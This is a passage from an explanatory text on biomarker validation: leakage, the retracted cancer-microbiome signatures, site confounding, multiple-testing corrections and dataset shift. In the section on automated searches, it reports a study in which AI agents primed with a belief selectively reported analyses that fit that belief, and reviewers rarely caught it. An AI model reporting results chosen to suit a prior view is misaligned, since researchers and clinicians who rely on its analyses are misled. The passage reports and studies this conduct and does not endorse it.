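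Some predictors enter the record only after a doctor has made the diagnosis. One model for predicting high blood pressure used the patient's blood-pressure drugs as a predictor, which makes prediction trivial for treated patients and does not help identify undiagnosed ones. The antimicrobial orders in the commercial sepsis model raised a similar problem. Software cannot reliably detect this kind of leakage, because someone has to know when and why each entry was made.

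Tuning on the test set is harder for readers to detect, because a published paper may mention only the winning model. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on the same 50 patients. Chance alone would give the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. If the versions made their errors independently, the best of the 20 would score about 82% on average. Versions of one model usually make similar errors, which would reduce this inflation but not eliminate it.

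Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers complete a "model info sheet", answering 21 questions to justify the split between training and test data, the predictors and the choice of test patients. Reviewers can challenge a wrong answer more easily than an omission in a methods section, but they still cannot verify the answers without the code and data.

### The cancer-microbiome signatures

Preprocessing was central to one of the best-known failures of a machine-learning biomarker. When a laboratory sequences a tumour, it also sequences the DNA of any bacteria and viruses in the sample. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for such DNA in 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of sequenced tumours. They reported distinctive microbial signatures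 for most of the major types, in blood as well as in tissue. In a separate group, they also used microbial DNA in the blood to distinguish 100 patients with prostate cancer, lung cancer or melanoma from 69 healthy people. According to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the paper, which appeared in *Nature*, had 610 citations by June 2024 and was key to the founding of the company Micronoma.

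Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate, but some of the microbes were implausible. Zimmer (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that adrenal tumours appeared to host a virus previously known only from shrimp, and that bladder tumours appeared to attract bacteria that grow on seaweed. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* and found serious errors in both the counting of microbes and the later processing of the counts.

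Poore and colleagues started with the DNA fragments that earlier software had failed to match to the human genome. Many of these were still human, because the matching is imperfect. The team compared them with a database of almost 60,000 microbial genomes, including unfinished drafts, which often contain stretches of human DNA mislabelled as microbial. The database did not include the human genome, so human fragments could match only sequences labelled as microbial. The original data gave an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* fragments per bladder sample, whereas Gihawi and colleagues found 36. Of the original bladder counts of ten or more, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

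Inflated counts only partly explain the near-perfect classifiers. The original team had also normalised the counts, adjusting them to remove differences between sequencing centres and machines. This turned zeros into other numbers, which differed by cancer type. None of the 79 adrenal tumours contained any fragments of the shrimp virus, but after normalisation 71 of them had the identical value of 3.078874655. Only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low, so a classifier could find 90% of the adrenal tumours from this meaningless number alone.

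Gihawi and colleagues then selected a part of the table in which every original count was zero, so that it held no information about cancer, and replaced the zeros with their normalised values. They ran the original team's code on the result, which covered 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes. The classifiers for 32 cancer types had a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%, and 14 of them performed at least as well as the published versions. Testing on held-out samples could not have exposed the problem, because the normalisation had marked the samples by cancer type before anyone trained a model.

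Gihawi and colleagues could not identify exactly where the normalisation went wrong. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point out that ten tumour types, including adrenal tumours, came from a single sequencing centre, so adjusting for centre could introduce information about cancer type into the data. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the centre alone would not separate adrenal tumours from the nine other types sequenced there.

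In February 2024, the original team (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues) defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. The team said it had never given the normalisation software the cancer types, and that within each sequencing centre, models trained on raw counts did as well as models trained on normalised counts. It also reported that only about 1% of the genomes in its databases contained human sequences, and that cancer-specific signatures remained when it reanalysed the data with newer methods. The comparison within centres is a reasonable argument that normalisation did not create the whole signal. But the raw counts still contained the counting error, and 1% of 60,000 genomes is 600, each of which can match many human fragments. A real signal also cannot explain the accurate classifiers built from zeros.

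*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, and all the authors agreed. The journal's editors wrote that expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them were no longer supported. More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of them, on cancer prognosis and drug response, after they could not reproduce its results with an updated analysis.

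Data from other patients have since supported a much narrower claim. *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* (Gihawi, Wood and Clark, 2025) examined 8,908 Genomics England patients with 22 cancer types and found that only colorectal tumours had unmistakably distinct microbes. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, because two newer sets of microbe counts agree on distinctive signatures for most of 24 cancer types. However, both sets come from the same TCGA sequences, so any contamination that entered the samples before sequencing would appear in both. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the result from new patients.

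### When separating the participants is not enough

A dataset can mislead in a similar way without any processing error. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, examined recordings of 65 people with Parkinson's disease and 68 without, who had walked over a pressure-sensitive walkway at their own pace. The data came from three sites. All 49 participants from JHOC had Parkinson's, and all 49 from Bayview were controls. Only VA-Seattle had both, with 16 patients and 19 controls.

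Sifat and colleagues followed the nested procedure with five outer and three inner groups, and repeated it 20 times. No participant appeared in both training and test data, and all preprocessing used only data from training participants. The researchers compared a model based on 159 gait features with models that used no gait data.

| Test | Information used | AUC (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|
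| Cross-validation, all sites | Gait | 0.882 |
| Cross-validation, all sites | Age and sex | 0.755 |
| Cross-validation, all sites | Site only | 0.955 |
| Cross-validation, all sites | Site, age, sex and gait | 0.950 |
| Cross-validation, VA-Seattle only | Gait | 0.668 (0.477–0.836) |
| Training at JHOC and Bayview, test at VA-Seattle | Gait | 0.576 (0.375–0.770) |

Site name distinguished patients from controls better than gait did. Pairing each of the 65 patients with each of the 68 controls gives 4,420 pairs, and ranking people by site alone puts 4,116 of them in the right order. The other 304 pairs, in which both people came from VA-Seattle, are ties, which count as half. The resulting AUC is 0.966, slightly above the cross-validated figure.

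The gait model could use the same pattern, because the gait features could also be used to identify the site. Among people with Parkinson's, they distinguished JHOC from VA-Seattle with an AUC of 0.956. Age may explain some of the differences between sites, since Bayview's controls were 79 years old on average and JHOC's patients were 66. The sites used the same equipment models and protocols, and Sifat and colleagues could not identify the remaining causes.

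The two lower results in the table are too imprecise to prove that gait is uninformative. Both come from 35 people, and their intervals include both chance-level and useful performance. Cross-validation within VA-Seattle also left only about 28 people to train each model, which would make even a real signal harder to detect. The study does undermine the 0.882 as evidence of a disease signal. Sifat and colleagues recommend that researchers tabulate diagnosis by site before selecting features, and test a site-only model alongside the clinical one. Both checks take little effort, and either would have revealed the problem here.

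### What sound internal validation can establish

If developers keep training and test patients apart at every step, internal validation estimates how well their modelling procedure would work on further patients from the same source. It allows a fair comparison between modelling methods and can save the cost of an external study if a model performs poorly. It cannot show whether the model responds to the disease or to something that accompanies the disease throughout the dataset. In *Multi-layer gut microbiome variation in type 2 diabetes*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2026) selected features separately in each round of cross-validation and reached an AUC of up to 0.91 in 82 people, half of them with diabetes. They acknowledge that the patients' medication may account for some of the differences in gut bacteria, and cross-validation within that group cannot show whether it does.

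A simple model shows why more internal testing does not help with a new hospital. Let μ be a biomarker's average performance across all the hospitals that might use it, and b the amount by which the development hospital differs from that average. An internal validation then measures

μ + b + sampling error.

Recruiting more patients at the same hospital reduces sampling error, and repeating the cross-validation averages out the luck of how the patients were divided, but neither changes b. In the gait study, the AUC was 0.882 with a standard deviation of only 0.014 over 20 repetitions, but all 20 used the same people from the same three sites. With data from a single hospital, developers cannot separate b from μ, however many patients they have. They need results from other hospitals to learn how much performance varies from one hospital to another.

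## How should a study correct for the many markers and models it tried?

Overfitting and leakage can inflate the result of a single model. If a team tries many markers and models, some useless ones will also look good by chance, even if the team tests each one properly. Good statistical corrections exist for this, but they work only if the team knows how many it tried.

### Ten thousand candidates and one hundred real markers

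Suppose a team measures 10,000 candidate markers in blood, of which 100 are related to a disease. The team compares each marker between patients and controls and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05. The study has 80% power, so each real marker has an 80% chance of passing. On average, 80 real markers pass, along with 495 (5%) of the 9,900 useless ones. Of these 575 hits, 86% are false. The 0.05 threshold limits how many of the useless markers pass, but it does not cap the percentage of hits that are false.

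If the team retests all 575 hits in a second cohort, at the same power and threshold, about 64 real markers (80% of 80) and 25 false ones (5% of 495) will pass again. The share of hits that are false falls to 28%. Requiring each effect to point in the same direction as before would remove about half of the 25 false markers, because a chance effect is equally likely to point either way. A second cohort removes most of the false markers, but significance in both cohorts is still weak evidence for a marker that began as one of 10,000.

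### Two error rates and how to control them

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For 20 independent tests of useless markers at the 0.05 level, this rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction keeps the rate at or below a chosen level α by testing each of m hypotheses at α/m. With 10,000 markers and an α of 5%, a marker counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.000005.

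The false discovery rate is more lenient. Let R be the number of markers that a study declares significant and V the number of those that are false. The rate is the average of V/max(R, 1) over repeated studies, according to *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control*. The "max" only prevents division by zero when there are no findings. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

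1. Choose the false discovery rate q to tolerate, for example 5%.
2. Sort the m p-values from the smallest, p(1), to the largest, p(m).
3. Find the largest k for which p(k) is at most kq/m.
4. Declare the k markers with the smallest p-values significant.

With 10,000 markers and a q of 5%, the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.000005, the same as Bonferroni's. The limit is 0.00005 for the tenth smallest and 0.0005 for the hundredth. The next table gives the average results for the invented study, assuming the tests are independent and the real markers are all equally strong.

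| Rule | Real markers found | False markers found | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| p < 0.05, first cohort | 80 | 495 | 86% |
| Bonferroni at 5%, first cohort | 4 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, first cohort | 11 | 0.6 | 5% |
| p < 0.05 in both cohorts | 64 | 25 | 28% |
| p < 0.05 in the first cohort, Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% in the second | 35 | 1.6 | 4% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, both cohorts pooled | 65 | 3.4 | 5% |

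The false discovery rate suits discovery, where a missed marker is lost and a false one leads only to an unnecessary follow-up test. A team with cheap follow-up tests could accept a q of 20%, which would give about 28 real markers and 7 false ones in the first cohort. The family-wise rate suits confirmation, where each claim has to be reliable by itself. If a team claims that its score predicts both recurrence and death, a doctor who wants to predict death needs that specific claim to be true, not just most of the team's claims. A study that tests one locked model on one hypothesis needs no correction, because m is 1.

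Pooling the cohorts finds the most real markers at a 5% false discovery rate, but it leaves no second cohort to test whether a marker found in one group of patients works in another. For a biomarker meant for other hospitals, the smaller list of 35 is usually more useful.

### When markers rise and fall together

Genes that work together tend to be active together, so their tests are not independent. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also remains valid under common forms of positive correlation, but it limits the share of false positives among reported findings only on average across studies, and the share in a single study can be much higher.

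Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, analysed simulated and real biological data in which no marker had a real association. The correction procedure correctly found no significant markers in more than 95% of the datasets, but in some of the others it declared up to 20% of all markers significant. With metabolite measurements, which are especially strongly correlated, the share sometimes reached about 85%. When many markers are correlated, they can all pass the threshold at once because of an unlucky sample of patients, so even a list of several hundred significant genes does not prove that any of them has a real association.

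The stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure allows for any form of dependence between markers. It divides every Benjamini-Hochberg limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of markers. For 10,000 markers, this sum is about 9.8. Kanduri and colleagues found that the procedure produced fewer and smaller bursts of false findings but missed more real effects. The team can also run a permutation test, shuffling the diagnoses among the patients many times and repeating the analysis each time. Shuffling breaks any link between the markers and the disease but preserves the correlations between markers, so the results show how many markers chance alone can flag. A second cohort also helps, because chance patterns in the first sample do not carry over to it.

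### Why selected effects shrink

When a real marker passes a threshold, its measured effect tends to be too large, because chance usually helped it pass. This is called the winner's curse. *Why Current Publication Practices May Distort Science* explains the name with an auction for oil-drilling rights. The firms' estimates of an oil field may be right on average, but the firm with the highest estimate wins, and it has probably overestimated.

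In the invented study, 80% power means that a real marker's true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, and a marker passes if its measured effect exceeds 1.96. The real markers that pass have an average measured effect of 3.15 standard errors, which is 12% too high. The Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 4.56, and the average for the real markers that pass rises to 4.97, which is 77% too high. A stricter correction removes false markers but exaggerates the effects of the remaining real ones more. If the team used that exaggerated effect to plan its next study, it would recruit only about a third of the patients it needed.

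*Comparison of effect sizes associated with biomarkers* (2011) examined 35 associations from biomarker papers with more than 400 citations each. In 30 of them, the highly cited paper reported a stronger effect than the largest study of the same association. Only 15 of the 35 associations were statistically significant in the largest study. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* found a similar pattern in psychiatry, neurology and four physical diseases. Even among 256 first reports that later meta-analyses supported, 59% had overstated the effect by more than half.

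The curse is not universal. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* compared prominent clinical studies with their replications and found no inflation on average. This may be because clinical trials usually test a few hypotheses named in advance, in fairly large samples, whereas biomarker studies often select from thousands of candidates.

### Random gene sets and breast cancer survival

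Even a properly corrected p-value can come from testing the wrong hypothesis. Cancer researchers have often argued that a biological mechanism matters in breast cancer because a "signature", a set of genes connected with that mechanism, is associated with patients' survival. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) checked this argument in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, using data on 295 patients from the Netherlands Cancer Institute. They began with three signatures that had no apparent connection with cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from the brains of mice defeated by other mice, and one from skin cells taken from different parts of the body. All three were significantly associated with survival.

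The team then compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Of the 47, 28 were not significantly better than random sets at the 5% level, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes had a p-value below 0.05.

These results mostly reflect a real signal, the rate at which tumour cells divide. Tumours whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and the activity of many genes varies with the rate of division. Venet and colleagues built an index of this rate from genes whose activity rises and falls with that of a known marker of dividing cells. Of all the genes measured, 58% were correlated with the index, so a large random set of genes almost inevitably picks up the same signal. When the team adjusted for the index, nearly all of the association with survival disappeared for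 both published and random signatures.

The p-values tested the hypothesis of "no association", which was already false for most large gene sets, so rejecting it provided almost no evidence about the particular mechanism. Correcting for multiple testing would not have helped, since 17% of all single genes remained significant after a false-discovery correction. To support a specific mechanism, a signature had to do better than random gene sets of the same size, or predict survival after adjustment for cell division. The team stressed that a signature that fails this test can still be clinically useful, because a doctor may not care why a score works.

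*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, a reply from the developers of a different signature, objected that the three odd signatures had only modest effects and had been tried in a single cohort, and argued that a random signature would fail in others. That is true of signatures fitted to noise, such as those the developers optimised by computer, which looked extremely strong in one cohort and were useless elsewhere. But it is not true of signatures that track cell division. When Venet and colleagues repeated their wider analysis in a second cohort, about half of 1,890 gene sets from a public database were again associated with outcome. External validation can confirm such an association without showing that the signature adds anything new.

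### Comparisons that no formula counts

The formulas need m, the number of tests. In the invented study m is known to be 10,000, but in a real analysis many choices are not counted. A team that considers four cut-offs, three endpoints, five subgroups and five types of model has 4 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 300 possible analyses. If it publishes only one, readers cannot correct for the other 299. The problem can arise even if the team ran only one analysis, because it might have chosen a different cut-off or subgroup if the data had looked different.

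Reasonable choices about how to analyse data can reverse a conclusion. *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals* describes a project that collected 1,208 ways of analysing the link between red meat and mortality, based on the published literature. When the project applied them to a single US health survey, 435 suggested higher mortality and 773 lower mortality.

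A recent search for marker genes for heart failure shows how choices accumulate in biomarker research. In *Integrated transcriptomics and machine learning reveal diagnostic biomarkers and immune–stromal remodeling*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model on heart tissue from 95 patients and 136 controls. They kept the six genes that all four models selected and called them a "6-gene diagnostic signature". In two other public datasets, however, they reported a separate AUC for each gene, and one dataset had measurements for only four of the six. The AUC for ITPK1 was 0.632 in one dataset and 0.984 in the other, which had just 27 samples. None of these ten single-gene tests evaluates a fixed six-gene score, so the good results among them are weak support for the signature.

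### Automated searches of public health data

Software has made it easy to try thousands of combinations. Data from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combines interviews, examinations and laboratory tests of people in the United States, are free to download, and a recent round recorded over 700 variables. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that used NHANES to link one factor to one health condition. About four such papers a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared between January and early October 2024.

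Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers proposing 28 significant associations. When Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to all 28 together, only 13 remained significant. The result depends heavily on the procedure. All 28 would have passed the ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because the largest p-value, 0.044, was below 0.05. Both calculations are probably too generous, because they count only the published associations and not the unknown number that researchers tried and discarded.

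The choice of which data to use can also be hidden. Of 14 papers on a blood index of inflammation, ten used only some of the available survey years. Two papers linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003–2018 and the other from 2017–2020, although data existed for 1999–2020. The papers did not give reasons for these choices, though there may be good ones.

The growth extends well beyond one survey. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) identified nine health datasets with unusual growth. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these datasets, 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. The excess doesn't measure how many findings are false, and some of the papers are surely sound, but many add little. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025)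 found 411 NHANES papers that examined the same factor and condition as another paper. Six papers in one year paired the same diet and lifestyle score with kidney disease. Because all six draw on the same survey, they are not independent confirmations, though a casual reader could mistake them for that.

AI agents can now do the whole analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, for example that coffee is healthy or that it is harmful. One of the four questions was whether a candidate biomarker, the ratio of two groups of gut bacteria, is linked to body weight. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68. On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results from the same data. When the researchers shuffled one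 dataset, on immigration and attitudes to welfare, to remove any real effect, the agents still disagreed in line with their beliefs.

An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and human experts, by majority, passed 31 of the 40 they checked. This shows that reading the final report is a poor way to detect a selective search. The experiment does not measure how biased ordinary AI analyses are, because the agents had been primed with a belief.

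Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tried to apply the lesson from the breast-cancer signatures when they audited an AI system called Kosmos. They compared its proposed 12-gene signature for prostate cancer recurrence with 5,000 random 12-gene sets in 248 patients. The signature ranked patients better than about 98% of the random sets, but 37% of the random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as strongly. They judged the signature uncertain and were more impressed by a single gene, CDO1, which predicted how breast-cancer cells respond to radiation better than 99.6% of random genes did. But Kosmos had analysed the same data before proposing CDO1. Among 10,000 genes, about 39 would do as well by chance, and a search could easily find one of them. A fair test would compare CDO1 with the best gene that an equally wide search finds in shuffled data or, better,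 would use new data.

### Wearing out a public test set

Multiple testing is also a problem when separate studies reuse a dataset over time. Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, imagine a researcher who tests two relationships in one dataset and gets p-values of 0.001 and 0.04. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.025, only the first is significant. If the researcher instead tests only the first, and a colleague later tests the second in the same data, each will use a threshold of 0.05 and both results will count as significant. The data and the tests are the same in both cases, so the delay and the change of researcher don't justify a different conclusion.

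Machine-learning researchers reuse test sets constantly, and each team can build on the scores of earlier ones. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows how this can increase error. If researchers choose k models without looking at the test results, the possible error on a test set of n cases grows in proportion to √(log k / n). If they adapt each model to earlier results, it grows in the worst case in proportion to √(k / n). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the possible error by about 1.7 without adaptation and by 10 in the worst case with it.

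The worst case seems to be rare in practice. When researchers built new test sets for the image collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, they found little or no overfitting from years of reuse, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of contests on the website Kaggle with a similar result. One explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so trying another one reveals little about the test set.

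That is reassuring for large test sets, but medical test sets are often small. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) studied papers from a leading medical imaging conference. In the papers on image classification, the median test set had 500 images, and the median accuracy gap between the best-scoring method and the runner-up was one percentage point. In 86% of these papers, the estimated probability that the best-scoring method was not really better exceeded 5%. Confirming a one-point gap would take at least eight times as many images. The estimates relied on assumptions about how often two models are right on the same images, but the conclusion held when the researchers varied those assumptions.

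Some medical fields also depend on very few datasets. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found that 43 of 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from electrical brain recordings used the same public collection. The high scores reported on that collection may partly result from so many attempts on the same data, although the review did not test this directly.

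### Choosing the best result at external validation

External validation can still make a model look better than it is if the team can choose which results to report. Suppose a score has a true AUC of 0.70, and a team tests it in five external cohorts, each with 50 patients who have the disease and 50 who do not. The standard error in each cohort is about 0.05, so the highest of the five AUCs will be about 0.76 on average. If the team instead tests five useless models in four cohorts each, and the tests are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 results will be significantly better than guessing.

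In the antipsychotic trials, for example, if Chekroud and colleagues had published only the best of their 20 pairings, they would have reported a balanced accuracy of 0.61, slightly higher than the average in cross-validation, instead of 0.54.

A signature can also succeed in several cohorts because researchers searched through many candidates. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes over five million signatures made from randomly chosen genes. Of these, 1,138 were significantly associated with outcome in each of three cohorts, but none of those was in a fourth. Someone who picked one of the 1,138 could have truthfully reported that it worked in three cohorts. If a team uses a cohort to choose between signatures, that cohort is tuning data, even if it comes from a different hospital.

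### Deciding before the data arrive

The simplest remedy is to name one primary hypothesis. For example, a study could test whether a locked score, at a stated cut-off, has a sensitivity above 80% in a named cohort. The result then needs no correction, and everything else in the paper counts as exploratory. But one hypothesis rarely covers everything a hospital wants to know, such as whether the score also works in women or in older patients.

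Hierarchical testing allows a few more claims. The team lists its hypotheses in order and tests each at the full 5% significance level, but stops at the first failure. It can make a false claim only if the first false hypothesis on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, an early failure also blocks tests of later results that look promising. In the NHS-Galleri trial, the main comparison failed, so the promising result for stage IV cancers could not be formally tested. More flexible versions divide the 5% among several hypotheses and, when one succeeds, reassign its share to those remaining.

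Registration, which means filing the hypotheses and analysis plan publicly before seeing the data, lets readers check that the team kept to its plan. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) illustrates why the timing matters. In it, eleven language models analysed simulated experiments with no real effect. When they could try several analyses on the complete data, they reported a false effect in 9.6–12.5% of the experiments, instead of the expected 5%. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4–7.9%.

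Registration is much weaker for data that are already public, because a researcher can run the analysis, like the result and then register the plan. Thompson and colleagues point out that, on a strict definition, any analysis of open data is exploratory unless the researcher registered it before the data's release. Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that, after the flood of NHANES papers, the publishers PLOS and Frontiers announced that they would no longer consider studies based only on that survey without additional research. This rule will exclude some good work, but it pushes researchers towards data they have not already searched.

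A fresh test set is the best protection against choices that nobody recorded, because no earlier decision can have depended on it. But it is expensive, and it stops being fresh once someone acts on the result. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), written by a team that included FDA scientists, describes a way to test successive versions of a medical algorithm on the same patients. The developer learns only whether each version passed. Even so, ten versions can follow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different paths of passes and failures, and a plain Bonferroni correction for all of them would require p-values below 0.00005. Feng and colleagues reduced this burden by passing the error allowance of each successful version on to later ones and by accounting for the similarity between versions. Their method works only if someone other than the developer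 keeps the test data and withholds the detailed scores.

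## What changes between cohorts, and how can the cause of a drop be found?

Even if a team locks its model, names one hypothesis and tests it once, the biomarker may do worse in a new hospital because the patients are sicker, the disease is rarer, the scanner is newer, or the same test result carries a different risk. These causes need different remedies, and some are not faults of the model.

### Three ways the data can shift

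Let x stand for a patient's inputs, such as a slide or a set of blood measurements, and y for the outcome. A cohort is a sample from the joint distribution p(x, y), which describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. It splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

Here p(y | x) is the probability of the outcome among patients with inputs x, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with outcome y.

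In a case-mix shift, which computer scientists call covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, the new hospital may treat older patients, but a 70-year-old with a given blood profile has the same risk in both places.

In a prevalence shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. The disease is rarer or more common in the new cohort, but patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it. This is plausible when the disease causes the inputs, as when a tumour changes how tissue looks on a slide.

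In a concept shift, the relation p(y | x) changes, so patients with identical inputs have different risks in the two cohorts. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for this. Hospitals may treat the disease differently, or their patients may differ in something nobody recorded, such as a gene alteration.

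A prevalence shift also changes p(y | x), but it multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor, whereas a concept shift can raise the risk for some patients and lower it for others.

Cohorts often differ in several ways at once, but performance measures can help identify the cause of a drop. For example, lower prevalence cannot explain why the Galleri blood test was less sensitive in the English screening trial than in earlier research, because sensitivity is calculated only among people who have cancer. Either the cancers or the way researchers counted them must have been different.

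### How prevalence changes a positive result

Suppose a score with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity moves from a specialist clinic, where half the patients have the disease, to a screening programme, where 2% have it. Its positive predictive value falls from 90% to about 16%, because 1,000 screening tests give 18 true positives and 98 false ones. The AUC stays the same, because the score separates sick from healthy people equally well in both places.

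Predicted risks also need correcting, and this is easiest in odds. A risk of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The odds of disease before testing fall from 1 to 1 in the clinic to 2 to 98, or about 0.02, in the screening programme. Multiplying 9 by 2/98 gives odds of 0.18, which is again a risk of about 16%. A model that still gave 90% would overstate the risk nearly sixfold. Developers who enrol equal numbers of patients and healthy controls create this problem for almost every later user, since hardly any clinic has a prevalence of 50%.

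### Why a correct model can have a lower AUC

Patients whose risks differ greatly are easier to rank than patients whose risks are similar, so the AUC depends on the case mix. Suppose a model predicts a rare outcome and gives every patient exactly the right risk p. Suppose also that the log-odds of that risk, s = ln[p/(1 − p)], are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ.

1. Because the outcome is rare, nearly all patients are free of it. Their scores therefore have a mean of about m and a standard deviation of about σ.
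2. A small risk is approximately eˢ, so patients with the outcome come from the higher scores in proportion to eˢ. Multiplying a normal curve by eˢ moves its mean up by σ² and leaves its spread unchanged.
3. If we pick one patient with the outcome and one without, the difference between their scores has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2.
4. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(σ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

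With a σ of 1.2, the AUC is about 0.80. If a new hospital treats a more uniform group of patients and σ is 0.6, the AUC falls to about 0.66, although every predicted risk is still right. Retraining on the same inputs would not help, because the predictions already use all the information in them. The lower AUC still matters to the hospital's doctors, because a score that gives most patients similar risks will change few decisions. Case mix can also make a model look better than it is. A test cohort of very ill patients and perfectly healthy controls has a wide spread of risks, and so a high AUC.

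### Scanners, assays and outcome definitions

The inputs are measurements, so p(x | y) can change even when the patients do not. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested this with models that find dividing cells, using images of 200 breast tumours from four slide scanners. The measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained on images from one scanner averaged 0.683 when tested on images from that scanner and 0.325 when tested on images from another.

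How much a change of scanner affects performance depends on the imaging technology. In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024), a change of scanner reduced performance in 11 of 14 settings. The loss was largest for magnetic resonance imaging, moderate for X-rays and minimal for computed tomography (CT).

A different scanner can also cause problems that a validation reporting only the AUC would miss. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) cites research in which scientists rescanned the same slides on other devices. The AUC stayed largely stable, but the predicted probabilities shifted, which changed the sensitivity at a fixed cut-off. If a new scanner adds 0.05 to every score, the ranking of patients and therefore the AUC stay the same, but more patients, both sick and healthy, score above the cut-off.

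Blood measurements can be altered before the sample reaches the laboratory. In *A Practical Roadmap for Clinical Translation of Metabolic Biomarkers*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) list fasting, time of day, clotting time, storage temperature and repeated freezing among the factors that alter metabolite levels. They argue that developers should drop a marker that is unreliable under routine handling, because correcting for it statistically afterwards tends to introduce problems elsewhere. This rule is strict but reasonable for a test that many laboratories will run.

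Sometimes the new hospital does not measure an input at all. In *SHIFT*, Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues (2026) studied one type of lung cancer using two public cohorts with data on 197 gene mutations and a US hospital cohort with data on only some of them. Filling the gaps with average values can distort the prediction, so they built a survival model that ignores genes with missing data.

The way the outcome is recorded can differ too. If one hospital scans its cancer patients every three months and another scans them only when they have symptoms, the first will record more recurrences within two years, even if the tumours behave identically. A model developed at one hospital will then look badly calibrated at the other.

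### Models that recognise the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the outcome in the development data for reasons unrelated to the disease. In the study of walking patterns in Parkinson's disease, the site name separated patients from controls better than gait did. Images contain many such features, and a neural network can use them even if the hospital's name is not an input.

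Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, examined slides from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which collects tumours from many hospitals. A neural network could identify the hospital that supplied a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 depending on the cancer. Predictions based on recorded patient characteristics were much less accurate, with an average AUC of 0.623, so most of each hospital's signature probably came from staining and scanning. Stain normalisation, which adjusts slide colours to a common standard, did not remove the signature, and the average AUC for each cancer stayed above 0.85 with every method tried.

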